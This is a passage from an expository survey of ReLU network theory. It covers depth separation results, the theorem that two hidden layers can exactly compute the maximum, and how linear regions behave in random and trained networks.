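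The shells in Eldan and Shamir's function are very thin, and their number grows with d, so the function gets steeper as the dimension rises. The difficulty of approximating it might therefore come from this fine detail rather than from the dimension itself. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) investigated this by studying radial functions on the unit ball whose slope never exceeds 1, requiring an approximation error of at most ε at every point of the ball.

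The answer surprised them. For any fixed ε, one hidden layer is enough, with a width of at most

exp(O(ε⁻⁹ log(d/ε)))

which is a power of d/ε and thus polynomial in d. The proof starts from units with random directions, whose combined output depends almost only on the norm. Several such combinations at different scales give the even powers ‖x‖², ‖x‖⁴ and so on, and a polynomial in these can follow any radial function with limited slope.

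The width is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but the exponent is a constant times (1/ε)^9. For ε = 0.1, that is a constant times a billion, so nobody could build the network. Safran and colleagues expect that the power 9 can be lowered, but with their method the width would still grow at least exponentially in 1/ε. They also proved that the width is polynomial in 1/ε when d is fixed.

The width can't be polynomial in both the dimension d and the inverse of the error at once. For the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), which Ren and colleagues later used, one hidden layer needs exponential width to reach an accuracy of order 1/d⁶ under some distribution over the whole input space. For radial functions, then, the second hidden layer is necessary only when the dimension is high and the network must also capture fine detail. Whether image classification requires both is an empirical question that these theorems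 don't settle.

Functions that are not radial behave differently. Safran (2026) reports in *Every Layer Counts* that a later paper found an exponential gap between one and two hidden layers on the unit ball for functions with limited slope and at constant accuracy. The result assumes that the shallow network's weights are at most exponentially large. The gap also depends on the input distribution. Safran cites a theorem by Hsu and colleagues that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of limited slope to a fixed accuracy if the inputs are spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1.

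### One more layer at every depth

For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's result, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Telgarsky's sawtooth doesn't fill this gap, because the deep network in that result needs more and more layers. In August 2026, Safran proved a separation for every depth. For every L ≥ 1 and d ≥ 2, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 that a network with L + 1 hidden layers computes with a width of order d⁴. Under a suitable distribution, any network with L hidden layers and a width of at most

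2ᵈ / (2dL)

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 30 inputs and three hidden layers, this rules out widths up to almost six million. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of 1/12, so the shallower networks can at best halve the error of a constant guess.

The proof uses folding. It begins with the function max(0, 1 − |x₁|) on a cube, which no linear function approximates with an error below 1/12. An extra hidden layer maps each of 2ᵈ tiny cubes onto this one, so the new function contains 2ᵈ small copies of the old one. Repeating this step L times gives the function for the corresponding depth.

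In the grid of Montúfar and colleagues, one flat boundary can pass through a large share of the cubes, so a few units can divide them all. Safran shifts the cubes slightly out of line until no hyperplane meets more than d of them. In three dimensions, a plane can cut four of the eight cubes before the shift but at most three afterwards. A first layer of n units then cuts at most nd of the 2ᵈ copies. On every other copy, no first-layer unit switches, so the layer is linear there and merges with the next one. The network has effectively lost a layer, and it faces the function from the previous step. Applying this argument once per layer shows that its error is at least

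(1/12) · (1 − nd/2ᵈ)ᴸ

Montúfar and colleagues used folding only to multiply regions, whereas here it leads to a bound on the error. The bound relies on an extreme distribution, however. To keep the slope at 1, Safran has to enlarge the tiny cubes, which moves them all exponentially far in d³ from the origin. Shrinking the construction to ordinary size makes the function exponentially steep instead. Such data has no obvious counterpart in practice.

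Vardi and Shamir had identified an obstacle to doing better. For functions and distributions of moderate scale, proving an exponential gap between networks with three or more hidden layers and deeper ones would also solve long-standing open problems about threshold circuits, which are networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Their theorem doesn't cover Safran's distribution. Safran suggests next trying to prove a gap between two and three hidden layers at moderate scale, which, as far as Safran knows, would have no such consequences.

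A function of moderate scale can already separate the two depths if the shallower network has to match it exactly. Safran describes a function on the cube [−1, 1]^d, with a slope of at most 2√d, that a network with three hidden layers can compute at polynomial width. A network with two hidden layers needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first layer to compute the same function. This bound doesn't settle whether two hidden layers of unlimited width can represent every piecewise linear function. The construction starts from max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|), which is the pyramid of the diamond network in d dimensions. Safran picks 2^(d−1) points where creases meet on the edge of the pyramid's base, and shifts them so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. The bound doesn't cover approximation, so a much narrower network might still come very close to the function.

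### Binary inputs

Exactness matters even more in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, where Krishnan and Mossel (2026) consider inputs of d zeros and ones. They assign each input a different prime number, and their function multiplies the square roots of the primes whose inputs equal 1. With three inputs, the possible values are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. None of these is a sum of rational multiples of the others, and the same holds for all 2ᵈ values for any d.

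A network with d hidden layers can compute the product by handling one input per layer. Each layer needs two ReLU units for this if its input feeds directly into it. Otherwise the network needs more units to pass the remaining inputs along.

The lower bound comes from counting paths from the inputs and biases to the output. Each path has a weight, the product of all the weights along it. With d binary inputs, the output is the sum of the weights of the paths that start at a bias or an input equal to 1 and pass only through active units. All 2ᵈ outputs are therefore sums of numbers from one fixed list. For L hidden layers of n ≥ d units each, the list has on the order of n^(L+1) entries. The sums can't include more independent values than the list has entries, so n^(L+1) must be at least of order 2ᵈ. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 100 inputs needs 2⁵⁰ units, or about 10¹⁵, if it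 has one hidden layer, and about 1,000 units per layer if it has nine.

This bound covers every depth without restricting the weights, but it depends on infinite precision. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuit can compute the first N binary digits of the same product, even when N is polynomial in d. The bound also does not show that one more layer ever makes an exponential difference, since the required width falls gradually as layers are added.

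A classifier outputs one of a few labels, not an exact real number, so the most relevant case would be a function with binary inputs and a binary output. Krishnan and Mossel show why no comparable theorem exists for this case. Two ReLU units can imitate a threshold unit on binary inputs, so ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits of about half their depth. A proof that polynomial-width ReLU networks need an ever-growing number of layers for some explicit function of this kind would also prove that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can't compute it. Proving such a limit on threshold circuits is a central open problem in circuit complexity.

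## Whether a function ever needs many layers

Depth separations compare networks of limited width. If width is unlimited, one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Computing a function exactly is harder, but two hidden layers are always enough. Until October 2026, nobody knew whether some functions need many layers for this.

One hidden layer is not enough to compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. In the plane, a unit in that layer bends the network's function along a whole line, by the same amount everywhere on it. If several units share a line, their bends can cancel only along the whole line. The function max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, so no network with one hidden layer can compute it, as Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth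 of ReLU Neural Networks*.

### Why the maximum is the hardest case

Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that any such function of d inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of d + 1 linear functions. A network can compute all the terms in parallel and add them in its output layer. So if L hidden layers can compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers, a network with L hidden layers can replace any ReLU network with d inputs, however deep.

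The maximum of two numbers takes one hidden layer of three units:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

The last two terms add up to y, and the first adds the amount by which x exceeds y, if it does. For four numbers, a network can compute the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results. The first results are weighted sums of ReLU outputs, so they can be merged into the weighted sums of the next layer, and two hidden layers are enough. Eight numbers take three. In general, finding the maximum of d + 1 numbers this way takes ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For images of 784 pixels, this gives ten hidden layers, which are enough to compute any function that a deeper ReLU network computes on them.

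### The conjecture and its refutation

Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network can compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers than the tree, which would mean that each added layer up to ⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ makes new functions possible. The smallest open case was the maximum of five numbers, which the tree computes in three hidden layers. They gave a computer-aided proof that two are not enough, assuming that no hidden unit bends in places unrelated to the bends of the maximum.

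Proofs for networks with restricted weights also supported the conjecture. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved it for integer weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert then proved that networks whose weights are finite decimals need at least ⌈log₃ m⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of m numbers.

With unrestricted weights, however, the conjecture is false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, with Hertrich among them, found a network with two hidden layers for five numbers. Its units must bend in the places that the earlier proof had excluded, with the extra bends cancelling in the output. Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, then reached twelve numbers by computer search. They combined terms of the form

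max(sum of pairwise maxima, another sum of pairwise maxima)

which two hidden layers can compute. The maximum doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, so they averaged each term over all orders and only had to check inputs sorted by size. On sorted inputs every pairwise maximum is simply one of the inputs, and finding the right combination becomes a finite system of linear equations, which they solved exactly.

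Both results also improved the bound for deeper networks, because a network can compute the maximum of many numbers by combining the maxima of smaller groups. The table shows how many numbers each method can handle.

| Hidden layers | Pairwise tree | Bakaev and colleagues | Rueß and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently used a similar method to find two-hidden-layer networks that compute the maximum of five to eight numbers. Their system for eight numbers had 21,953 equations and 193,623 unknowns, and the one for nine was too large for them to solve exactly. They called it "completely open" whether any constant number of hidden layers is enough. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two are enough.

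Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*. They gave two proofs, both developed with substantial help from AI models, and published a computer-checked version of one. For d ≥ 2, some functions therefore require exactly two hidden layers.

### Building a maximum from pyramids

The construction pairs each polytope (a flat-sided convex shape) with a function. A polytope with corners p₁, …, p_k corresponds to the function max(p₁·x, …, p_k·x). The maximum of three numbers corresponds to a triangle, the maximum of four to a tetrahedron, and the maximum of more than four to a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron. ReLU(z − y) corresponds to a line segment. If one cuts a polytope in two, the functions of the two pieces add up to the function of the whole polytope plus the function of the cut surface.

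A triangular prism, for example, splits into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a four-sided base, which share a triangle. Written as functions, this says

max(w, x, y, z) = max(w, x, y) + max(w, x, z) + ReLU(z − y) − max(z, max(w, x) + ReLU(z − y))

The formula can be checked in two cases. If z ≤ y, the ReLU terms are zero and the last maximum cancels max(w, x, z), leaving max(w, x, y). If z > y, the last maximum equals z − y + max(w, x, y), leaving max(w, x, z). Besides maxima of three numbers, the formula uses only a segment, which takes one hidden layer, and the pyramid, which takes two. The pyramid's function is the larger of a single number and a sum of pairwise maxima and ReLUs, so the first hidden layer computes the terms of the sum and the second compares the sum with the single number.

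The tree also handles four numbers with two hidden layers, but pyramids still work for larger m. In one proof, Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex by a factor of m and cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. For m = 3, this cuts the enlarged triangle into three copies of the original and three parallelograms. A parallelogram is the sum of two segments, so its function is easy. In general, m of the pieces are copies of the original simplex and the rest are sums of lower-dimensional shapes.

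The proof then covers the same pieces with overlapping pyramids, some counted positively and some negatively. To show that the overlaps cancel correctly, it treats the coordinates of a point as the steps of a walk towards a target level. The only walks that remain after the cancellation are those that step up whenever they are below the target and down whenever they are above it, so the paper calls them thermostat walks. The maximum of m numbers is then a weighted sum of m! · 2^(m−2) pyramids, each with weight 1/m! or −1/m!, plus a remainder.

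The remainder is a sum of functions that each stay constant along some direction. Such a function effectively has one fewer input, so we can write it using maxima of m − 1 numbers. By induction, two hidden layers can compute those maxima.

### The cost in width

The recursion makes the second hidden layer enormous, with a width of order 2 to the power of a multiple of m². Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, removed the recursion and obtained widths of O(m²) for the first layer and 2^(O(m log m)) for the second. In this "Caterpillar Net", the pyramids come from arranging the numbers as a path with further numbers attached like legs, and each link contributes one ReLU. For four numbers, one such term is

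max(w, z + ReLU(y − z) + ReLU(x − y))

This sum equals the maximum if x ≥ y ≥ z, because it then simplifies to x. But if w = y = 0 and x = z = 5, it gives 10 instead of 5. Averaging over many arrangements with positive and negative signs removes such errors, except for a remainder that simpler terms correct.

Zimmermann's formula gives exact widths. The table compares them with those of the pairwise tree, listing the units in each hidden layer.

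| Numbers | Pairwise tree | Caterpillar Net |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, 3 | 11 and 314 |
| 6 | 9, 5, 3 | 22 and 315,872 |
| 8 | 12, 6, 3 | 37 and 496,868,850 |

These widths are not the smallest possible. For six numbers, the network in Myrisiotis's *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) needs only 17 and 41 units in its two hidden layers. But the first layer of the Caterpillar Net is close to optimal for large m. For 100 numbers it has 5,051 units, and a lower bound that Zimmermann cites requires at least 4,817. Zimmermann found no lower bound for the second layer that grows with m, so nobody has shown that the exponential width is necessary. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (Myrisiotis, 2026) lists as open whether a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum with polynomial total size, where size includes the digits of the weights.

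The best general lower bound on width is much smaller, but it covers more than two layers. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that a network with L hidden layers needs a width of at least

0.1 · m^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1))

to compute the maximum of m numbers, for L from 2 up to log₂(log₂ m) − 1. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. For two hidden layers, Safran improves the constant to about 1/8. With 1,000 numbers, the wider layer then needs almost 125,000 units, whereas the tree gets by with 1,500 in its widest layer but has ten layers.

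For two hidden layers, the proof starts by removing the biases, which at most doubles the width, and arranging that every first-layer unit depends on at least two of the numbers. It then marks one such pair for each unit. If fewer than about m²/4 of the roughly m²/2 possible pairs are marked, a classical theorem about graphs guarantees three numbers with no marked pair among them. Every first-layer unit then depends on at least one number outside this trio. Giving the outside numbers extremely negative values stops all first-layer units from switching while the trio varies between 0 and 1. The first layer is then linear, so the single remaining hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible. For deeper networks, Safran finds a larger set of numbers in the same way and removes one layer at a time.

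The precision of the weights matters too. Myrisiotis points out that if a network with two hidden layers and rational weights computes the maximum of m numbers, a common denominator of its weights must be divisible by every prime p with p² < m. For 1,000 numbers, the denominator must be a multiple of 200,560,490,130, the product of the primes up to 31. Computers store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators are powers of 2, so no network on a computer can compute the maximum of ten or more numbers exactly with two hidden layers. On bounded inputs, though, rounding the weights changes the result only slightly.

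Cheng (2026) proved in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers but not the maximum itself, so the only obstacle is dividing by two. For seven numbers, the smallest multiple such a network can compute is either two or six times the maximum.

### Linear regions do not determine depth

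For any ten-layer ReLU classifier, there is a network with two hidden layers that gives every input the same class scores. Because the two networks compute the same function, they have the same linear regions. But the shallower network has no third to tenth layer in which features could gradually become more abstract. The number of linear regions in a function, however large, therefore does not by itself mean that a network must build a gradual hierarchy of features to compute it.

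A function with few linear regions can also need more than one hidden layer. The maximum of three numbers has only three regions but needs two hidden layers, while a single layer of 50 units on two inputs can produce 1,276 regions. Safran notes that simple region counting can't give a lower bound like the one above, because the maximum has so few regions.

The number of linear regions in a function does limit how small a network computing it can be. By Serra and colleagues' formula for networks with one input, two equally wide hidden layers need at least 2⁵⁰ − 1 units each, about 10¹⁵, to match the sawtooth that a hundred layers of two units produce. The results of Eldan and Shamir, and Safran's separation for every depth, also concern width, so they don't conflict with the two-layer theorem.

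For a classifier of 784-pixel images, the known two-layer replacement is impractically large. Zimmermann's formula allows a second layer whose width is a number with around 2,500 digits, for just one of the maxima in Wang and Sun's sum. A network may therefore need intermediate layers to stay small. But the layers of the pairwise tree, for example, save units by comparing numbers in rounds, and these rounds don't depend on how the inputs are labelled.

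## How many regions ordinary networks have

Montúfar and colleagues, Telgarsky and Safran all chose the weights of their networks by hand. In practice, a network starts with random weights, which gradient descent then changes. Hanin and Rolnick studied such networks in two 2019 papers, the first of which was *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. They found that, with random weights, the average number of regions depends mainly on the total number of units N and hardly at all on the number of layers. In their experiments, training changed the number of regions only by a small factor.

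### Regions along a line

Suppose the input moves along a straight line, with t marking its position. Each time a unit switches, the input enters a new activation region, so counting regions means counting switches. Write a unit's z as s(t) + b, where b is its bias and s(t) is the weighted sum of its inputs. The unit switches wherever s(t) crosses the level −b. If the bias is random with probability density ρ, the expected number of switches between positions 0 and 1 is

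∫₀¹ |s′(t)| ρ(−s(t)) dt

for given values of the other weights and biases. A steep s(t) passes more levels per step, so it is more likely to cross the one that matters. If the density never exceeds C_bias and the average slope never exceeds C_grad, a unit switches at most C_bias · C_grad times on average, and all N units together switch at most N times as often. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* also proves a lower bound proportional to N for standard initial weights.

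A unit switches many times only if its s(t) crosses the same level repeatedly. The sawtooth network achieves this with slopes that double in every layer. Shrinking each layer's output would keep the slopes moderate, but the teeth would then be so small that s(t) would cross the level repeatedly only if the bias were chosen precisely. Random weights are unlikely to produce either arrangement, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient descent also has trouble learning them.

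Depth affects the bound through C_grad. With the standard initial weights, C_grad is at most C · exp(C(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L)) for some constant C. For ten layers of 100 units, the sum in the exponent is only 0.1. For layers of two units, as in the sawtooth network, the sum is L/2, so the bound grows exponentially with depth. The result is therefore not very informative about very deep, narrow networks, which are also numerically unstable at the start of training.

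Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, worked out the exact average for very wide random networks with one input. Over the whole line, each unit switches once on average, whichever layer it is in, so the network has about N linear regions. They also calculated where the switches occur. Between A and B, a unit in layer k switches on average

(1/π) · [arctan(√2 B / (√k σ_b)) − arctan(√2 A / (√k σ_b))]

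times, where σ_b is the standard deviation of the biases. If σ_b is 1, a first-layer unit switches 0.61 times on average between −1 and 1, and a tenth-layer unit only 0.27 times. Near the origin, a unit in a later layer thus adds fewer regions than one in an early layer.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, reached the same density starting from finite-width networks. They also showed that almost every switch changes the slope of the output. A switch can leave the slope unchanged only if all units in some later layer are inactive, which has a probability of about one in a million for a layer of 20 units.

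### Planes and higher dimensions

In their second paper, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to d inputs. They assume that the weights and biases have continuous distributions, and they limit the gradients and the biases. For every unit, every input and every m, the average of the m-th power of the length of z's gradient must be at most C_gradᵐ. The joint density of any k biases, given all other weights and biases, must be at most C_biasᵏ. Then, in any sufficiently large cube, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

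(T·N)ᵈ / d!

if N is at least d, where T depends only on C_grad and C_bias. If N is smaller than d, the bound is 2ᴺ.

A single layer of N random units makes about Nᵈ/d! regions in the whole input space when N is much larger than d. Hanin and Rolnick expect roughly this number however many layers the N units are divided into. They argue that, with standard weights, the gradient of z varies equally in all directions and by the same amount in every layer, so a later unit should cut as many regions as an earlier one. They did not prove this for the whole space, but their counts on planes agree with it.

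For two inputs and layers of 20 units, the table compares this estimate with the number of regions that the folding construction guarantees.

| Hidden layers of 20 units | Total units N | Random weights, about N²/2 | Folding, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 200 | 211 |
| 2 | 40 | 800 | 21,100 |
| 3 | 60 | 1,800 | 2,110,000 |

With folding, each additional layer multiplies the number of regions by 100. With random weights, the second layer multiplies it by 4, the third by 2.25, and a tenth would multiply it by only 1.23. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for exponential growth: every layer cuts every existing region into at least C pieces, for a fixed C greater than 1. A random network is far from meeting this condition, because a tenth layer that adds only 23% more regions must leave at least 77% of the existing ones uncut.

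The theorem is much less informative about the full space of images than about lines, planes and other low-dimensional slices through it. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for a network of 60 units the bound is 2⁶⁰, the number of all on/off combinations. The first layer of 20 units alone makes 2²⁰ regions, about a million, in that space. Even for 1,000 units and T = 1, the formula gives more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the number of on/off combinations for a network of that size.

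### How hard it is to count

Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions on a line or plane exactly by adding the units one at a time, from the first layer to the last. They split an existing region if the new unit's z had different signs at different corners of that region. The method also works in more dimensions, but it slows down as the number of regions grows.

A fast method for counting regions exactly in every network is unlikely to exist. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even with one hidden layer and under all six definitions of a linear region. Their proof uses networks built from graphs, where each region corresponds to one way of giving every edge a direction without creating a cycle. Counting those ways is known to be #P-hard.

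A computer can quickly decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, but with two hidden layers this is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. For any logical formula, Stargalla and colleagues build a network whose output is zero everywhere except for a small bump at each combination of 0s and 1s that satisfies the formula. The network has a second linear region only if such a combination exists. With three hidden layers, even estimating the number of regions to within a factor of about 2ᵈ is NP-hard.

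### What happens during training

For *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several shapes on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98%. They counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, the number of regions was close to N for every shape. It fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of N throughout the 20 epochs.

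The second paper repeats the experiment on planes through the origin and two training images, with ten training runs per network and five planes per run. The network with three layers of 20 units started with about 1,800 regions, and the number again fell slightly and then recovered. It stayed far below the 2,110,000 that suitable weights could produce.

The distance from an input to the nearest boundary did the opposite, first growing and then shrinking, but it stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that this happened because networks first learn general patterns, which need few regions, and later fit individual samples.

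The theorem alone doesn't guarantee these results, because training could make C_grad and C_bias much larger. The total number of regions can also stay stable while their locations change. When Özkan and Hirsch trained networks on medical data, units switched less often between samples of the same class and more often between samples of different classes.

MNIST may be too easy to require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks where more regions should help. They replaced some MNIST labels with random ones, which a network can only memorise. In a network with three layers of 32 units, the number of regions along a line rose only slightly with the share of random labels. They then trained networks of the same shape to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions started at about 96²/2 = 4,608 and increased during training, more so when there was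 more to memorise. When there was most to memorise, training failed and the number did not increase in the same way. No learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the initial number.

Raghu and colleagues suggested that larger initial weights would lead to more patterns. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this confuses the density of regions with their total number. Multiplying all biases by c only enlarges the arrangement of regions by a factor of c. Multiplying all weights by c has the same effect on the regions as dividing the biases in layer k by cᵏ, so it mostly moves them closer together. In the memorisation task, the initial weight scale had little effect on the total number of regions before or after training.

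### Why noise destroys the constructions

The very large number of regions in a sawtooth network can be fragile. Hanin and Rolnick drew a version in which 3k + 4 units produce 2ᵏ teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the regions disappeared.

This is compatible with the argument of Montúfar and colleagues that small enough changes to the weights preserve every region, because how small they must be depends on the network. Suppose the first tent in a ten-layer sawtooth network reaches a height of only 1 − δ instead of 1, while all later layers are exact. The second layer then maps the peak to 2δ instead of 0, and the error doubles with each layer, reaching 256δ at the ninth. Near this point, the tenth layer should switch twice, as the ninth layer's output falls through 1/2 and rises through it again. If δ exceeds 1/512, the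 output stays above 1/2 and both switches disappear. Each additional layer halves this tolerance. An error of 0.1 is about 50 times too large for ten layers, and the noise affected every layer at once.

The average number of regions also limits how likely extreme cases are. If random networks with three layers of 20 units have 1,800 regions on average, at most one in about 1,170 can have 2,110,000 or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above 1,800. The true share is probably far smaller. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (2021) similarly observes that widely different numbers of regions all occur with positive probability in maxout networks, but the expected number has an upper bound.

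### Whether more regions help

If ordinary training does not produce many regions, one could try to build them in. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) does this for networks with one input and four units per layer. Each layer computes a tent whose peak can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the output is a weighted sum of the resulting sawtooths. Gradient descent first moves the peaks instead of changing the weights directly. A network with L layers has 2ᴸ linear regions wherever the peaks end up. The network then trains in the usual way.

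They did not leave this to gradient descent because the gradient reflects only tiny changes to the weights. If a unit's z never crosses zero on the relevant inputs, a tiny change won't make it cross, so the gradient contains no information about the region that a larger change would create. In one of their networks with standard random weights, the first two layers added no regions.

The method worked well on simple curves. For x³ between 0 and 1, with five layers, the lowest squared error in 30 runs was 7.9 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary networks. A network that started with the same tents but skipped the first phase reached 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, so both the starting weights and the constrained training contributed. However, the construction was designed for smooth curves that bend in only one direction, and the main tests used such curves. The number of regions is unlikely to explain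 the whole gain, because five such layers guarantee 32 regions, while the average for wide random networks would suggest about 21 for the same number of units.

In an experiment on ImageNet, Milkert and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of VGG-16 with their own and retrained them. Their version was ahead early in training, but both networks reached about the same final accuracy. Milkert and colleagues suggest that classification may not need very precise decision boundaries.

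Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, had similar results with a different method. They penalized large values of z for the training samples, which moves the units' boundaries closer to the data, and reduced the penalty during training. On 500 random points in the plane, the penalty increased the number of regions and improved performance. On ImageNet, it raised early accuracy, but final accuracy was the same or only slightly better. The penalty also changes the scale of the values inside the network, so the early gain may not come from the extra regions. The maxout paper reports that new ways of choosing initial weights can improve training, but the cause is similarly uncertain because some of them aim for more regions and others only keep the size of the outputs stable.

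### Fewer regions on harder tasks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Expressivity Saturation* that a network can use fewer of its potential regions when the task demands more. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units on randomly labelled random points in a square, and counted all regions inside the square. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Training points | Before training | 1,000 epochs | 10,000 epochs | 50,000 epochs |
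|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 68 | 41 |

With 200 to 500 points, the number of regions increases with the difficulty of the task, as in Hanin and Rolnick's memorisation experiments. With 5,000 points or more, the number falls sharply. The highest average at any stage was 4,341 regions, whereas the folding construction guarantees more than 34 million for a network of this shape.

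The collapse looks more like a failure to learn than a response to task complexity, which is how Qi and colleagues describe it. With about 2,300 weights and biases, the network has little chance of memorising 10,000 random labels, and random labels contain no pattern to learn. A nearly constant output is then close to the best it can do, and that takes few regions. Images of the networks trained on 10,000 points support this explanation, because they show no useful decision boundary. The size of the collapse also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, a simpler optimiser left 962 regions after 10,000 epochs, not far below the starting number. Qi and colleagues limit their conclusion to small networks with few inputs. In their shorter experiments with three inputs, the decline was milder. After 100 epochs on 100,000 points, the network with layers of 32 units still had about half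 of its original 12,657 regions.

The same paper reports how many units a network needs in practice to learn a function with a known number of linear pieces. Four units in one layer can represent any function with four pieces on an interval. But when Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equal layers, the smallest one that fitted such a function to within 0.02 had 108 units. For 16 pieces it had 144, and for 24 or 32 pieces no network with up to 192 units succeeded. These networks could represent far more pieces than the task required, so training was the limit.

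In the passage that links regions to class-specific units, Davel and colleagues refer to the many additional regions that later layers create. In the plane example above, the third layer of 20 units does add about 1,000 regions, but 20 more units in a single layer would add just as many. In the counts made so far, trained networks do not show the rapid growth in regions with depth that the claim about deeper layers relies on.

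## How regions relate to classes in a trained network

An added layer can split a network's activation regions but never merge them, so the number of regions can only stay the same or grow with depth. The number of different activation patterns that a class's samples produce in a layer can still fall with depth, as it did in the networks of Davel and colleagues. A region count therefore can't show whether deeper layers are class-specific. The positions of the region boundaries are more informative. In several experiments, training thinned out the boundaries around samples of the same class and concentrated them between classes, most strongly in the later layers.

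### Regions accumulate, layer patterns do not

A new layer adds entries to the activation pattern of the whole network, so two inputs whose patterns already differ will still have different patterns. However, the same two inputs can have different patterns within the first layer and the same pattern within the second.

This can happen even in a network with a single input x. Suppose the first layer has the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which add up to |x|, and the second layer has ReLU(|x| − 1) and ReLU(1 − |x|). The table shows the patterns for four inputs, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

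| Input | Layer 1 pattern | Layer 2 pattern |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 1 | 1 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 1 | 0 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 0 | 1 0 |

The first layer makes two activation regions, which meet at zero. The second layer cuts each in two, at −1 and at 1, giving four regions that each contain one of the inputs.

If the classes are "|x| above 1" and "|x| below 1", the two samples of a class have different patterns in the first layer and the same pattern in the second, so layer perplexity, the effective number of patterns per class, falls from 2 to 1. If the classes are instead the negative and positive inputs, perplexity rises from 1 to 2 with the same weights and regions.

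A network with these weights can't recognise signs, because its second layer gives −1.5 and 1.5 the same outputs. But a network that recognises signs perfectly can have the same four activation regions. Its second layer could consist of ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(1 − x), since x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Subtracting the second output from the first gives −2.5, −1, 1 and 2.5 for the four inputs, so the sign is always right, but perplexity still rises from 1 to 2. Two accurate classifiers, each for its own task, can thus have the same activation regions while one becomes more class-specific with depth and the other less.

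Real classifiers can have both very many regions and class-specific layers. In the MNIST networks of Davel and colleagues, almost every test image had its own activation pattern in the first layer, so it also had its own activation region in the full network. Yet in the late layers, nearly all images of a class shared one pattern.

At the other extreme, *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network for two classes of Fashion-MNIST in which a single activation region contained more than 98% of the training images. It also reports a region that contained images of both ankle boots and bags. Within a region the network computes one linear function, which can separate the classes without any unit switching on or off. Regions therefore need not correspond one-to-one with classes.

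### Switches within and between classes

If all samples of a class share an activation pattern in some layer, each unit in that layer is either on for all of them or off for all of them. The boundaries of a class-specific layer should therefore separate samples of different classes more often than samples of the same class. Özkan and Hirsch measured something close to this by moving the input in a straight line from one sample to another and counting how often units switched along the way.

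They used the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which contain 30 measurements for each of 569 breast masses, 212 malignant and 357 benign. They split the data into training and test samples in ten ways and trained five networks on each split. The networks reached a test accuracy of about 97%. All paths ran between test samples, except control paths, which ran between random points whose coordinates had the same spread as the data. Because the networks are piecewise linear, every switch could be located exactly by solving linear equations.

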